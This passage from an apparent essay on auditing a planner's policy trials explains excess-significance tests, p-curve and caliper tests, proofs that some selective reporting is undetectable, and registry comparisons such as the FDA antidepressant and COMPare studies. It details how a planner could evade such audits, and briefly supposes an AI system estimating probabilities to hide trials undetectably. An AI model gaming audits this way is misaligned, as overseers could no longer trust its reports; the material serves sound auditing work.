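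One remedy is to use the effect found in the largest trial, which chance and selection usually inflate least. The 2026 review *Risk of cancer in periodontal disease* does this, then repeats the test with pooled estimates. An auditor can also calculate how large the true effect would have to be for the number of successes to stop looking suspicious. Ioannidis and Trikalinos call this effect size the limit estimate. For 18 successes in 20 trials, power would have to be about 76%. In trials the size of the phone-call study, that means an average gain of about 0.53 points. Someone who knows the field can judge whether 20 policies could plausibly average a gain that large.

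### The Francis dispute

The psychologist Greg Francis brought the test to a wide audience by applying it to individual articles. He estimated the probability that a repeat of all the experiments in an article would succeed at least as well as the originals, and treated a probability below 0.10 as a sign that something was wrong. He reported that 83% of the articles he examined in *Science* and 82% of those in *Psychological Science* fell below that threshold.

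In *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test* (2014), Simonsohn took a well-known framing effect that 36 laboratories had tested, kept only the 31 significant results, and ran the excess significance test on those. It gave p = 0.03, correctly indicating that some results were missing. Simonsohn called this inference pointless, because no researcher publishes every null result and because the test does not show whether the effect is real. P-curve analysis of the same 31 results did show that the effect was real.

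Etz's blog post *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* sides with Francis's critics. Francis replied in the comments that knowing a field is biased doesn't tell anyone which articles to doubt. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research*, also reject the premise that every set of studies is biased in a way that matters. They cite a survey of 83 psychology meta-analyses in which only 29% of the effects were significant, and note that selection removes few results when power is high.

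Simonsohn's objection is much weaker when one planner owns all the trials and must report every one. The planner may or may not have followed that rule, so an auditor learns something new from evidence of a breach. Simonsohn also complained that the test is about researchers' behaviour and not about the world, but the auditor wants to know about the planner's behaviour.

His other complaint, that a significant excess may be trivial, applies fully here, and Francis conceded that he had no measure of the excess's size. Schimmack argues similarly in *The Irony of Testing for Bias with the Same Tools That Created It* (2026) that a harmless amount of selection can produce a significant test in a large literature, while severe selection can go undetected in a small one. An auditor should therefore report the estimated excess and its uncertainty, not just a verdict. For example, if 100 trials have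 50% power and the planner hides half of the failures, 67% of the reported trials will be successes, an excess of 17 percentage points.

Simonsohn also accused Francis of selective reporting, because Francis published critiques of some articles without reporting every analysis he had run. Francis answered that his reasons for choosing an article don't affect his conclusion about it. This is a poor defence for an auditor, who could easily test one department after another until one failed. Testing the whole portfolio once avoids this problem.

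### What counts as a set of trials

Morey (2015), in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"*, objects that the binomial calculation treats the number of trials as fixed, when researchers often decide whether to run another experiment after seeing the last result. Suppose a laboratory runs experiments with 40% power, stops at its first failure and reports everything. Any set of five experiments from this laboratory will contain four successes and one failure. The test gives that set a probability of 0.087, so an auditor using the 0.10 cutoff would wrongly flag every such set.

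Francis responded that such errors would be very rare, and that successes still make up the expected share of experiments when the number of experiments can vary. Both seem to be right. The laboratory would reach a fifth experiment less than 3% of the time, and across all its sets, long and short, 40% of the experiments would succeed. The error arises when someone tests only the long sets.

A portfolio makes this easier to avoid. An auditor can define the set as every trial the planner began in a given year, including short runs that failed early. If the planner chooses which runs to submit, Morey's objection applies in full.

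### When true effects differ

Owning the whole portfolio doesn't help with heterogeneity, and probably makes it worse. The original test assumes that all the trials share one true effect. That may be reasonable for ten trials of the same drug, but a planner with 200 different policies will have some that work well and some that do nothing.

Suppose that 100 of the policies have no effect, and the other 100 work well enough for their t-statistics to scatter around 3. The average t-statistic across all 200 is about 1.5, so an auditor who assumes a common effect will put the power of every trial at 32% and E at 65. But honest trials would produce about 90 successes, 85 from the policies that work and 5 from the rest. The auditor would calculate that the probability of at least 90 successes is less than 1 in 10,000, and would accuse an honest planner.

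The test can also err the other way, by passing a planner that hides its failures. Suppose the t-statistics scatter around 1 for half the policies and around 5 for the other half. About 117 of the 200 trials will succeed. If the planner hides all 83 failures, the remaining t-statistics average about 4.6, which implies power of 99.6%. The probability of 117 successes in 117 trials is then about 0.65, so the test doesn't flag the planner.

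Renkewitz and Keiner explain that variation between trials causes false alarms when the assumed common effect implies power below 50%, and missed bias when it implies power above 50%. In their simulations, false alarms became severe with as few as 10 studies at a level of variation typical of psychology. They warn against using the original test on more than 10 studies, a limit that excludes most portfolios worth auditing.

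Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance*, propose a repair that takes the variation into account. The auditor estimates the mean true effect, μ, and the standard deviation of true effects, τ. If true effects follow a bell curve, the chance that a trial with standard error s is significant in the policy's favour is

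Φ((μ − 1.96s) / √(s² + τ²))

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a number. In the portfolio where half the policies do nothing, adding the small chance of significance in the other direction brings E to about 85. Ninety successes then have a probability of about 0.28, and the honest planner is safe.

Schimmack argues that this repair makes the test far too cautious. In *Power Failure*, a 2026 post on Replication Index, he simulated studies with an average power of about 50% and widely varying effects. The repaired test detected the bias 95% of the time when 90% of the failures were missing, but only 30% of the time when 80% were missing. His own Incredibility Test, which calculates each study's power from its own result, detected it 98% of the time.

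He blames the extra variance in the formula, which he says treats real variation as uncertainty. That explanation is doubtful, because adding the two variances correctly averages power over effects that follow a bell curve. A better explanation, which he gives in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), is that the mean is estimated from the selected results, so the estimate is inflated, as in the original test.

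That paper also weakens the case for his alternative. It compares six tests across 5,184 simulated conditions, and none reached 80% power on average. The two best were z-curve and a model that estimates how likely insignificant results are to be published, and both did better than the Incredibility Test. Where a fifth of the significant results were false and selection was gradual, these two detected the bias 33% and 21% of the time, even with 1,000 studies.

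### Reporting enough failures to pass

The test works best against a planner that reports only successes. If the planner reports all its trials and searches within a few of them, as in the running example, the excess may be too small to detect. Even an auditor who knew the true power of every trial in that example would calculate a probability of about 0.16. A planner that hides trials can pass the test by reporting some of its failures.

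Suppose a planner runs 60 trials, each the size of the phone-call study, and each policy truly adds 0.39 points, which gives each trial 50% power. Thirty trials succeed, with an average estimated gain of 0.55 points, and thirty fail, with an average of 0.23. The planner reports every success and a random selection of the failures. The table shows the typical result, first for an auditor who estimates power from the reported average and then for one who somehow knows the true power.

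| Failures reported | Average reported gain | Estimated power | Probability using estimated power | Probability using true power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.39 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 56% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 66% | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 79% | 0.0008 | one in a billion |

An auditor who relies on the planner's own results to estimate power would pass the planner with 20 of its 30 failures hidden. But the planner would still have to report ten failures, which reduces its overstatement of the average gain from 41% to 20%. If the auditor knew the true power, the planner could hide only about ten failures, and the overstatement would fall to 8%. An independent estimate of power, for instance from the auditor's own trials, would therefore help a great deal.

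Publishing some failures lowers a planner's average reported effect, and the size of the drop depends on how well its policies work. Renkewitz and Keiner simulated literatures in which one study in ten was published regardless of its result and the rest were published only if significant. When the true effect was zero, the average published effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 when all failures were hidden. When the true effect was 0.2, the average was 0.41, compared with 0.52. A planner whose policies have a small effect therefore gives up little by publishing a tenth of its failures, because its successes outnumber them.

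To pass the test, a planner also needs its failures to come from trials large enough to have had a reasonable chance of success. If the planner in the table, which has 30 successes, added ten failed trials with 10% power each, E would rise by only one and the probability would be about 0.02, so the test would still flag it. The planner can run larger trials on policies it doesn't care about, but it still has to recruit the people and record the policies as failures.

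## What the distribution of reported results can and cannot reveal

Counting successes discards most of the information in a set of results, because a t-statistic of 2 and a t-statistic of 5 both count as one success. An auditor who has every reported t-statistic can instead check whether honest reporting could have produced their distribution, called the t-curve.

### The honest model

If a planner reports a trial honestly, the t-statistic is

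T = H + Z

where H is the true effect divided by the standard error, and Z is noise that follows the standard bell curve. For phone calls that add 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.2, H is 1.5. H differs from policy to policy, and the auditor doesn't know how.

An honest t-curve is therefore an average of many bell curves, one around each policy's H, all with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging such curves cannot create a jump, a kink or a narrow spike. The resulting curve also cannot have a variance below 1, because noise alone contributes a variance of 1. If a reported t-curve breaks one of these rules by more than chance allows, no set of true effects can explain it, so something has distorted the results.

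The model also restricts p-values, as Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich showed in *Detecting p-hacking* (2021). The algebra is simplest for a one-sided test, which counts only results in the policy's favour. For a policy with true effect h, measured in standard errors, the height of the p-curve at a given p-value is

exp(h·c − h²/2)

where c is the t-statistic that has that p-value. When h is zero, the height is 1 everywhere, which is the flat curve of a useless policy. When h is 1.5, the height is 10.6 at p = 0.01 and 3.8 at p = 0.05.

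Three restrictions follow. First, c falls as p rises, so the curve for any policy that helps slopes downwards, and so does the average over many such policies. Second, the slope flattens as p rises, and the higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign, a property called complete monotonicity. Third, the formula is largest when h equals c, so the curve cannot exceed exp(c²/2), which is about 3.9 at p = 0.05. Whatever the policies' effects, no more than about 4.2% of honest one-sided results should fall between 0.04 and 0.05, or at most eight or nine on average in a portfolio of 200 trials.

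These rules have exceptions. If many policies do harm, a one-sided p-curve can slope upwards even when no results are gamed. Elliott and colleagues give an example in which the true effects centre on −2.5 standard errors. Two-sided tests avoid this problem. Complete monotonicity can also fail for tests of several effects at once.

Only the upper bound can reveal best-of-k search, because the lowest of several independent p-values still has a smooth, falling and completely monotone p-curve. Suppose a planner runs eight independent analyses of every trial, none of its policies works, and it always reports the best result. Then 5.8% of its p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05, above the 4.2% limit. In the running example, though, the planner games only 20 of its 200 trials, which would add about one result to that band, far too few for a test to detect.

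### Looking for a jump at the threshold

The caliper test, which Gerber and Malhotra introduced in 2008 in a study of political science journals, checks for a jump in the t-curve at 1.96. The auditor counts the t-statistics in a narrow window on each side, such as 1.76 to 1.96 and 1.96 to 2.16. If the curve is smooth and the windows are narrow, the two counts should be about equal. A large surplus just above 1.96 suggests that someone turned near misses into successes or left them out.

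Even without gaming, the t-curve need not be level at 1.96. If every policy has a true effect of three standard errors, the curve is still rising there, and 55% of the results in the window fall above the threshold. A portfolio of 200 such trials would put only about 19 results in the window, so the surplus would rarely matter. With 5,000 trials, the window would hold about 465 results, and a test at the 5% level would usually indicate gaming where there was none. For this reason, Elliott and colleagues leave caliper tests out of their power study. A narrower window reduces false alarms but leaves fewer results to count.

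The size of the jump depends on what the planner reports when its search fails. Suppose again that none of the policies works, and the planner makes up to eight independent tries per trial, stopping at the first t-statistic above 1.96. If all eight fail and the planner reports the last one, as in an example from Faridani, the t-curve is nearly nine times as high just above the threshold as just below it. If the planner reports the best of the eight failures, the curve is about 9% higher just above the threshold. Both jumps are detectable with enough data, but 200 trials would be too few to detect the smaller one.

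### How often the tests catch a search

Elliott and colleagues measured how well six tests detect each kind of search. In their simulations, half of the researchers searched and half reported their first result. Each simulated literature started with 5,000 p-values, and the tests used only those below 0.15. The true effects followed a distribution fitted to published randomised trials in economics.

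The table gives the percentage of simulated literatures that the tests flagged. The band test compares two narrow bands of p-values just below 0.05. The jump test looks for a break at 0.05. The shape test checks that the p-curve falls, flattens as it falls, and stays below its upper bounds. The last column gives the highest percentage that any of the six tests flagged under best-of-k search. "Instruments" are outside sources of variation that economists use to estimate causal effects. The last two rows are ways of choosing a standard error.

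| What researchers search over | Threshold search, band test | Threshold search, jump test | Threshold search, shape test | Best-of-k search, highest of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 3% | 18% | 79% | 5% |
| Instruments | 3% | 9% | 25% | 5% |
| Time lags in the standard error | 33% | 16% | 26% | 5% |
| Grouping of observations in the standard error | 9% | 13% | 39% | 5% |

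All the tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so they detected best-of-k search no better than flagging literatures at random would. Their power was slightly higher when there was no true effect, but it still reached at most 14% against best-of-k search.

The band test did well only against searches over time lags, which are slow searches and so leave p-values bunched just below 0.05.

Best-of-k search is harder to detect than threshold search and also tends to distort results more. In a simple model in which researchers choose between two control variables, Elliott and colleagues show that best-of-k search exaggerates the effect more because it always takes the larger estimate.

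Hiding failures is much easier to detect, as long as the planner hides them abruptly. When significant results were ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, the shape test flagged more than 99% of literatures and the jump test more than 91%, even with best-of-k search. But when the chance of publication fell smoothly as the p-value rose, the shape test flagged only 5% to 10% of the best-of-k literatures. An auditor who gets a clear rejection should therefore suspect missing trials at least as much as searches within trials.

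### When gaming leaves an honest-looking curve

Faridani proves that for some kinds of gaming no test can have high power, so low power does not always mean that a better test remains to be found. He defines selective reporting as undetectable if it changes the t-curve but some other set of true effects, honestly reported, would have given exactly the same curve. A test that rarely flags honest planners must then also rarely flag a planner who reports selectively in this way, because both produce the same t-curve.

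The simplest case needs almost no mathematics. Suppose a planner's true effects, in standard errors, follow the standard bell curve, so that on average its policies do nothing. The planner analyses each trial in two independent ways, with errors B and C, and reports the larger t-statistic. If A is the true effect, the reported t-statistic is

A + max(B, C)

with A as the effect and max(B, C) as the noise. Now swap the labels. Suppose an honest planner runs one analysis per trial, with ordinary noise A, and its true effects happen to be distributed like the larger of two draws from the bell curve. Its reported t-statistic is max(B, C) + A. The sum is the same, so the two t-curves are identical.

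The honest planner's policies have an average effect of 0.56 standard errors, or 0.11 points in trials the size of the phone-call study, while the gaming planner's policies have an average effect of zero. An auditor could not tell the two planners apart even with a million t-statistics from each.

Faridani extends this to the best of k analyses whose errors have correlation ρ. The best error equals the average error plus the amount by which the best exceeds the average. The average follows a bell curve with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, and it is independent of the excess. Honest noise needs a variance of 1, so there is a shortfall of (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k). If the true effects include an independent bell-shaped component with at least that much variance, the component can make up the shortfall, and the excess passes for part of the true effects. The search is therefore undetectable whenever

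s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

where s² is the variance of the bell-shaped component. The rest of the variation in true effects can take any form.

For k = 8 and a standard error of 0.2 points, the condition works out as follows.

| Correlation between the eight analyses | Variance needed | Standard deviation needed in true effects | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.19 points | 0.28 points |
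| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.13 points | 0.20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 points | 0.13 points |

The true effects of policies meant to raise wellbeing could easily vary this much. A planner who runs more analyses needs hardly any more variation in true effects to hide the search, because 1 − 1/k is already close to 1. With 59 independent analyses, the standard deviation needed rises only from 0.19 to 0.20 points, while the average exaggeration rises from 0.28 to about 0.46.

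An auditor can detect a search for the best result if the true effects do not vary. When every policy has an effect of exactly zero and the planner reports the best of eight independent tries, the t-statistics have a variance of 0.37. Honest results cannot have a variance below 1, so the auditor would notice. When the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the auditor cannot detect the same search.

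Understated standard errors are even easier to hide. Suppose every policy has no effect and the planner always halves its standard error, so that about 33% of its trials come out significant. Each reported t-statistic is then twice a standard normal variable, so its variance is 4. An honest portfolio would produce the same distribution of t-statistics if its true effects, measured in standard errors, were normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3. In the phone-call trials, the auditor would see a standard error of 0.1 and conclude that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, when they are all zero. Faridani shows that understatement can be hidden this way for any distribution of true effects, as long as the amount of understatement does not depend on the estimate.

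A planner that is more selective about which standard error it reports can leave a detectable jump in the curve. If it picks a small standard error for favourable estimates and a large one for unfavourable ones, the curve jumps where the estimate changes sign. If it stops at the first standard error that gives a significant result, the curve jumps at the significance threshold.

Hiding whole trials can also be undetectable. Suppose a planner calculates the probability that each trial's true effect is positive given its result, and reports the trial with that probability. By Bayes' rule, the reported t-curve is the same as if the planner had tested only policies with positive effects and reported every trial. If the true effects follow the standard bell curve, the planner reports half its trials, and a third of the reported policies do harm.

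The planner can replace zero with a higher cutoff. If true effects have no upper limit, this can shift the apparent effects upwards by any amount without being detectable in the t-curve. Seeing the standard errors separately does not help the auditor if the planner also uses them. So an auditor can't set an upper bound on exaggeration from reported t-statistics alone, although Kudrin has shown how to estimate a minimum share of results affected by selection.

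The exact result requires the planner to know how its true effects vary and to decide at random which trials to report. No public body is likely to do this deliberately. But a committee might come close if it became gradually more willing to report a trial as the result looked more promising, and an AI system with hundreds of past trials could estimate the probabilities fairly well.

### Why no test can detect a little gaming

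Threshold search is always detectable with enough data, but a planner has a limited number of trials. Faridani shows that if true effects cover a continuous range of values, even a detectable kind of gaming can't be detected when it affects too small a share of the results. The critical share is of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results.

At that scale, the difference between the gamed portfolio and an honest one with a slightly different mix of true effects is smaller than sampling noise. A valid test can flag the honest portfolio at most 5% of the time, so it can't flag the gamed one much more often than that.

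For 200 trials, 1/√n is about 7%, and the planner in the running example games 10%. The 7% is a rough guide, not a sharp limit, but it suggests that the gaming in this portfolio is about as large as the noise. With 20,000 results, the figure would be 0.7%. Noise also helps explain the low power in Schimmack's comparison of six tests. Better methods can help with severe gaming, but they cannot remove the limit set by noise.

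### The projection test

No test can detect every form of gaming. Faridani designed his projection test to detect all the forms that are detectable, given enough reported results. It measures the distance between the reported t-curve and the closest curve that honest reporting could produce.

The auditor first summarises the reported t-statistics as 41 averages, each describing one aspect of the curve's shape. A computer then finds the honest portfolio that comes closest to those averages by mixing about 3,000 possible true effects, mostly between −6.5 and 6.5 standard errors. It resamples the data many times to see how large a gap between the reported averages and the closest match could arise by chance. When one article or trial reports several results, it resamples them together because they are not independent. If the actual gap is too large to be chance, the auditor concludes that no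 honest portfolio explains the curve.

Given enough data, the test will detect any distortion that honest reporting could not produce, even one without a visible jump. Other tests check only for particular signs, such as a jump at 0.05.

Rounding is a problem for all of these methods. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.2, the t-statistic comes out at exactly 2, and many such papers together create a false spike just above 1.96. Researchers often add random noise to smooth the spikes, but this can change the test's result. Faridani calculates the most that rounding could move his statistic and adds that amount to the threshold for rejection. He also drops results so coarsely rounded that the t-statistic is uncertain by more than 0.5.

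He applied the test to 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018. He found significant distortions in all four research designs he examined, including randomised trials, under each of four ways of handling rounding, with p-values no larger than 0.04. Seven older tests detected no significant distortions after the usual random noise was added.

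The economics result is informative, but it depends partly on where the test is centred. Faridani centres it on 1.96, where selection should be most visible. Without that adjustment, only randomised trials and instrumental-variable studies still show significant distortions. An auditor should therefore choose the centre in advance. The test could also reject because many t-statistics do not follow the honest model in the first place.

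The finding for randomised trials also matters for the power study, because Elliott and colleagues fitted their realistic effects to randomised trials from the same collection. The collection's compilers considered those trials the least affected by p-hacking, but if selection distorted them too, the simulated effects may be less realistic than intended.

Faridani then tested 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Each trial had at least 100 participants. The p-value was 0.99, so the test does not reject every large collection of real data. This result is much weaker evidence that the trials were honest, because selection that the test cannot detect would give the same result. Cochrane's reviewers also try to find unpublished studies, which should reduce the number of missing failures.

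Faridani compared eight tests on realistic data by repeatedly drawing 1,500 medical trials that had at least two outcomes and simulating outcome switching in some of them. Some simulated researchers always reported their most significant outcome, while others switched only if their main outcome was insignificant. Only the projection test had meaningful power against either practice without raising too many false alarms. He did not include three newer tests by Kudrin, which may also do well. An auditor checking a planner's 200 trials would have far less data than these simulations used.

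### What a clean curve leaves open

If the test rejects, no mix of true effects is likely to have produced the reported t-curve, provided that the t-statistics follow the honest model and the auditor has allowed for rounding. If it doesn't reject, some mix of true effects could have produced the curve without gaming, but when true effects vary, this is often the case for gamed portfolios too.

These limits apply to an auditor who has only the reported statistics. Copas and Jackson showed in 2004 that an auditor who also knows what share of trials went unreported can calculate the most that hiding them could have biased the average. Suppose a registry reveals that the planner reported 180 of 200 trials of the phone-call size and did not search within them. Even if it hid the 20 trials whose errors lowered their results the most, it would have raised the average reported effect by only about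 0.04 points. If it reported half its trials, the maximum would be 0.16 points, the same amount the planner in the previous section gained by hiding all 30 of its failures.

Raw data also provide information that the t-curve lacks. An auditor who used them to recalculate the standard error of the phone-call trial would get 0.2 and see that a reported 0.1 needed explaining. The auditor could also run the other analyses that the planner could have chosen.

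New experiments can distinguish even the two planners whose t-curves are identical. If an auditor repeated a random sample of their trials and reported every result, the honest planner's policies would again average about 0.56 standard errors, and the gaming planner's would average about zero.

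## Comparing registries with reported outcomes

An auditor cannot determine from reported statistics alone how far a planner has exaggerated its effects, partly because they leave out the trials and outcomes that the planner chose not to report. A registry can fill some of that gap. It is a database, usually public, in which researchers describe a trial and its main outcome before the trial begins, and it dates every entry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring trials to be registered in advance to be considered for publication.

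The auditor compares what the planner registered with what it later reported. Unlike the statistical tests, this comparison points to particular trials, and it works as well on one trial as on 200.

### How the comparison works

The auditor begins by listing every trial the planner started. Most should be in the registry, but budgets, ethics approvals and contracts with survey firms may reveal trials the planner never registered.

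Researchers can edit their registry entries, so the auditor also has to choose a version, normally the last one dated before the first participant joined. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, first looked for a protocol (the full plan of a trial) dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the registry's archive to recover the entry from that time.

The auditor then matches the registered outcomes with the reported ones. An outcome has several parts, and the planner can change any of them. In the phone-call trial, the parts are the measure (life satisfaction from 0 to 10), the time point (three months), the metric (the final rating or the change since the start) and the summary (the average or the share of residents above 7). The auditor also checks the analysis, including whether the comparison adjusts for age. Goldacre and colleagues counted each time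 point as a separate outcome but did not insist on identical wording.

The auditor then classifies each discrepancy. A registered main outcome may be missing from the report or appear only as a secondary one. A secondary outcome may have become the main one, or the main outcome may be entirely new. If the city leads its report with loneliness and moves life satisfaction to an appendix, it has introduced a new main outcome and downgraded the registered one. The auditor also notes whether the report declares the change, and whether the change replaced a statistically insignificant result with a significant one.

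Finally, the auditor counts the trials that never led to a report. Confirming that no report exists takes some persistence. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, searched databases and reference lists, contacted the drug companies, and sent them certified letters with a deadline before concluding that a trial was unpublished.

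This comparison is slow and requires judgement. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, so a portfolio of 200 trials would take 200 to 1,400 hours. For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues had more than one person rate the same trials. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.81 when they compared versions of a registry entry, but only 0.46 when they compared an entry with a publication. Many publications never name their main outcome, so the raters had to work out which one it was.

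### What a complete list reveals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps an unusually complete list of trials. Before a drug company has results, it must register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, along with the exact methods of analysis. The company therefore can't choose which trials to list based on their results. It must later submit the raw data and the results from those methods.

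Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with articles in medical journals. They classed a trial as questionable if, for example, its main outcome was not significant but several secondary outcomes were.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
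| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. In the 11 trials that the journals presented as positive against the FDA's judgement, the registered main outcome was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that outcome out and two played it down.

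The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The published trials had an average effect of 0.37 by the FDA's figures. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and changes within the published trials account for the other 0.04. An auditor who looked only for missing trials would have overlooked about 40% of the overstatement.

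Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. If a planner publishes its own reports, journal rejection cannot explain a missing one.

A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the list to 105 antidepressant trials and found ten negative ones that had been published as positive. It notes that nobody could have known this without the FDA's reviews. Another five articles reported a negative result but still concluded in their summaries that the drug worked. An auditor should therefore compare the planner's results with the registry, and its conclusions with its results.

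Reporting has since improved, but only partly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

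Registration rules and a 2007 US law on reporting results may have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large and covered only four drugs. Five of the eight negative trials that were not published accurately tested a single drug, vilazodone. The study's list of trials gives no public registry number for any of those five, so an auditor with only the public registry would probably have missed them.

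### How journals and authors respond to discrepancies

To see what would happen if someone reported every discrepancy at once, Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that lets researchers change their outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change in their report. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct.

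Even so, the trials reported only 76% of their registered main outcomes correctly and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying so. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had a discrepancy that warranted a letter to the journal. A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a letter, so the 13 trials (19%) that left out a registered main outcome altogether are a better guide to how many were seriously misreported.

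The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days.

Some of the editors' reasons were weak. Editors at two journals said they lacked the space to report every registered outcome, yet trials in both had added several unregistered ones. Editors at the *New England Journal* also said that readers could make the comparison themselves, which would take up to seven hours per trial. The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that researchers sometimes learn during a trial that a registered outcome was a poor choice, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change.

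In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from the trials' authors. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters. Some cited protocols that readers could not see, and others promised to report the missing outcomes later. Goldacre and colleagues found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly every reply, though they were themselves a party to the dispute.

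One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before "unblinding", the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. The argument is persuasive in a blinded drug trial, because a change made before anyone can compare the groups cannot depend on the result. It is much less persuasive in a policy trial, where staff know which residents get the calls and may see ratings as they come in. For those trials, the start of the trial is the safer deadline for fixing outcomes.

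An auditor who finds discrepancies needs to be able to publish them without the planner's consent. Telling reviewers privately may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review, mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

### How common discrepancies are

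The same review covers 89 articles that compared registrations or protocols with publications. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a main outcome. The rate varies so much between articles that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. All but two of the 89 articles dealt with clinical trials or systematic reviews, so there is little evidence on how often discrepancies occur in policy experiments.

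More recent trials do no better. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues randomly sampled 130 medical trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them in time, and 24 of those 69 (35%) had substantive discrepancies between their registered and reported main outcomes. Another 27 were registered late, typically by almost two years, and 28 did not mention registration at all. Only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) had both a timely registration and a main outcome that matched it.

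*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a recent study in the *BMJ*, examined studies that compare treated and untreated groups without random assignment. Of 124 registered studies, 60 (48%) had switched a main outcome, and only two explained why. In 57 studies, the switch involved more than omitting an outcome, and 44 of those switches (77%) favoured significant results.

The 77% suggests selective reporting, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. The study counts a switch as favouring significance if, for instance, it downgrades an insignificant outcome. If 70% of registered outcomes were insignificant, 70% of downgrades made at random would count as favouring significance.

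### What the latest entry hides

Suppose the city registers life satisfaction as its outcome in March, sees in November that the calls had no effect on it, and changes the entry to loneliness in December. Its January report will then match the registry, and the change will be visible only in the entry's history.

To measure how often this happens, Holst and colleagues downloaded every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres. In 393 trials (23%), the main outcome in the registry changed after the trial began. In 142 (8% of all trials), the change was major, meaning that researchers added or dropped a main outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. Researchers made major changes between completion and publication in 49 trials, and after publication in 36.

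They then compared a random sample of 292 trials with their publications. In 161 (55%), the main outcome changed at some stage, and only two of the 161 publications reported the change. In 41 trials (14%), the publication matched the latest registry entry but earlier versions differed. An auditor who read only the latest entry would have missed a quarter of the trials with changes. Most of these hidden changes were small, such as an added detail, but 13 were major.

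Software can download the histories, so checking them takes little work compared with reading the reports. Yet many earlier comparisons may not have checked them. The 2023 review included 35 articles for which it could not establish which version of the registry had been used.

### Weak points and remedies

The simplest way to keep a choice open is to register a vague outcome. If the city registers only "resident wellbeing", it could use any of four questionnaires at either of two time points, and report either the average or the share above a cutoff. All 16 possible outcomes would match the entry, so comparing it with the report would reveal no discrepancy. If the outcomes were independent and the calls had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result in the policy's favour would be 33%.

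Registry entries are often vague, and only 24% of the cohort studies in the *BMJ* fully specified their main outcomes. In *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier report based on the same screening of 9,965 registry records, Song, Jespersen and colleagues found that researchers most often left out how they would summarise the outcome within each group.

A pre-analysis plan, filed before the data arrive, settles more of these choices by setting out the outcomes, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. In the strictest version, the planner writes the analysis code, tests it on made-up data and deposits it, and the auditor later runs it on the real data. This fixes the calculation, but staff can still coach residents, drop awkward cases before the data reach the code, or invent ratings.

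It is harder to establish whether such commitments change researchers' behaviour. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites studies in which preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results. This could be because registration reduces p-hacking, but it could also be because careful researchers are more likely to register. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which concerns research on language software, raises the opposite possibility, that a public commitment makes researchers more invested in their idea and biases how they interpret results.

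A planner can also register many outcomes. The trials in COMPare averaged 12 secondary outcomes each, and *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found registry entries with as many as 16 main outcomes. Each outcome adds a chance of a lucky result. The auditor can require a single main outcome, or divide the significance threshold by the number of outcomes, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.004 for 12 outcomes. Neither rule stops the planner from choosing an outcome that is easy to change and matters little to residents.

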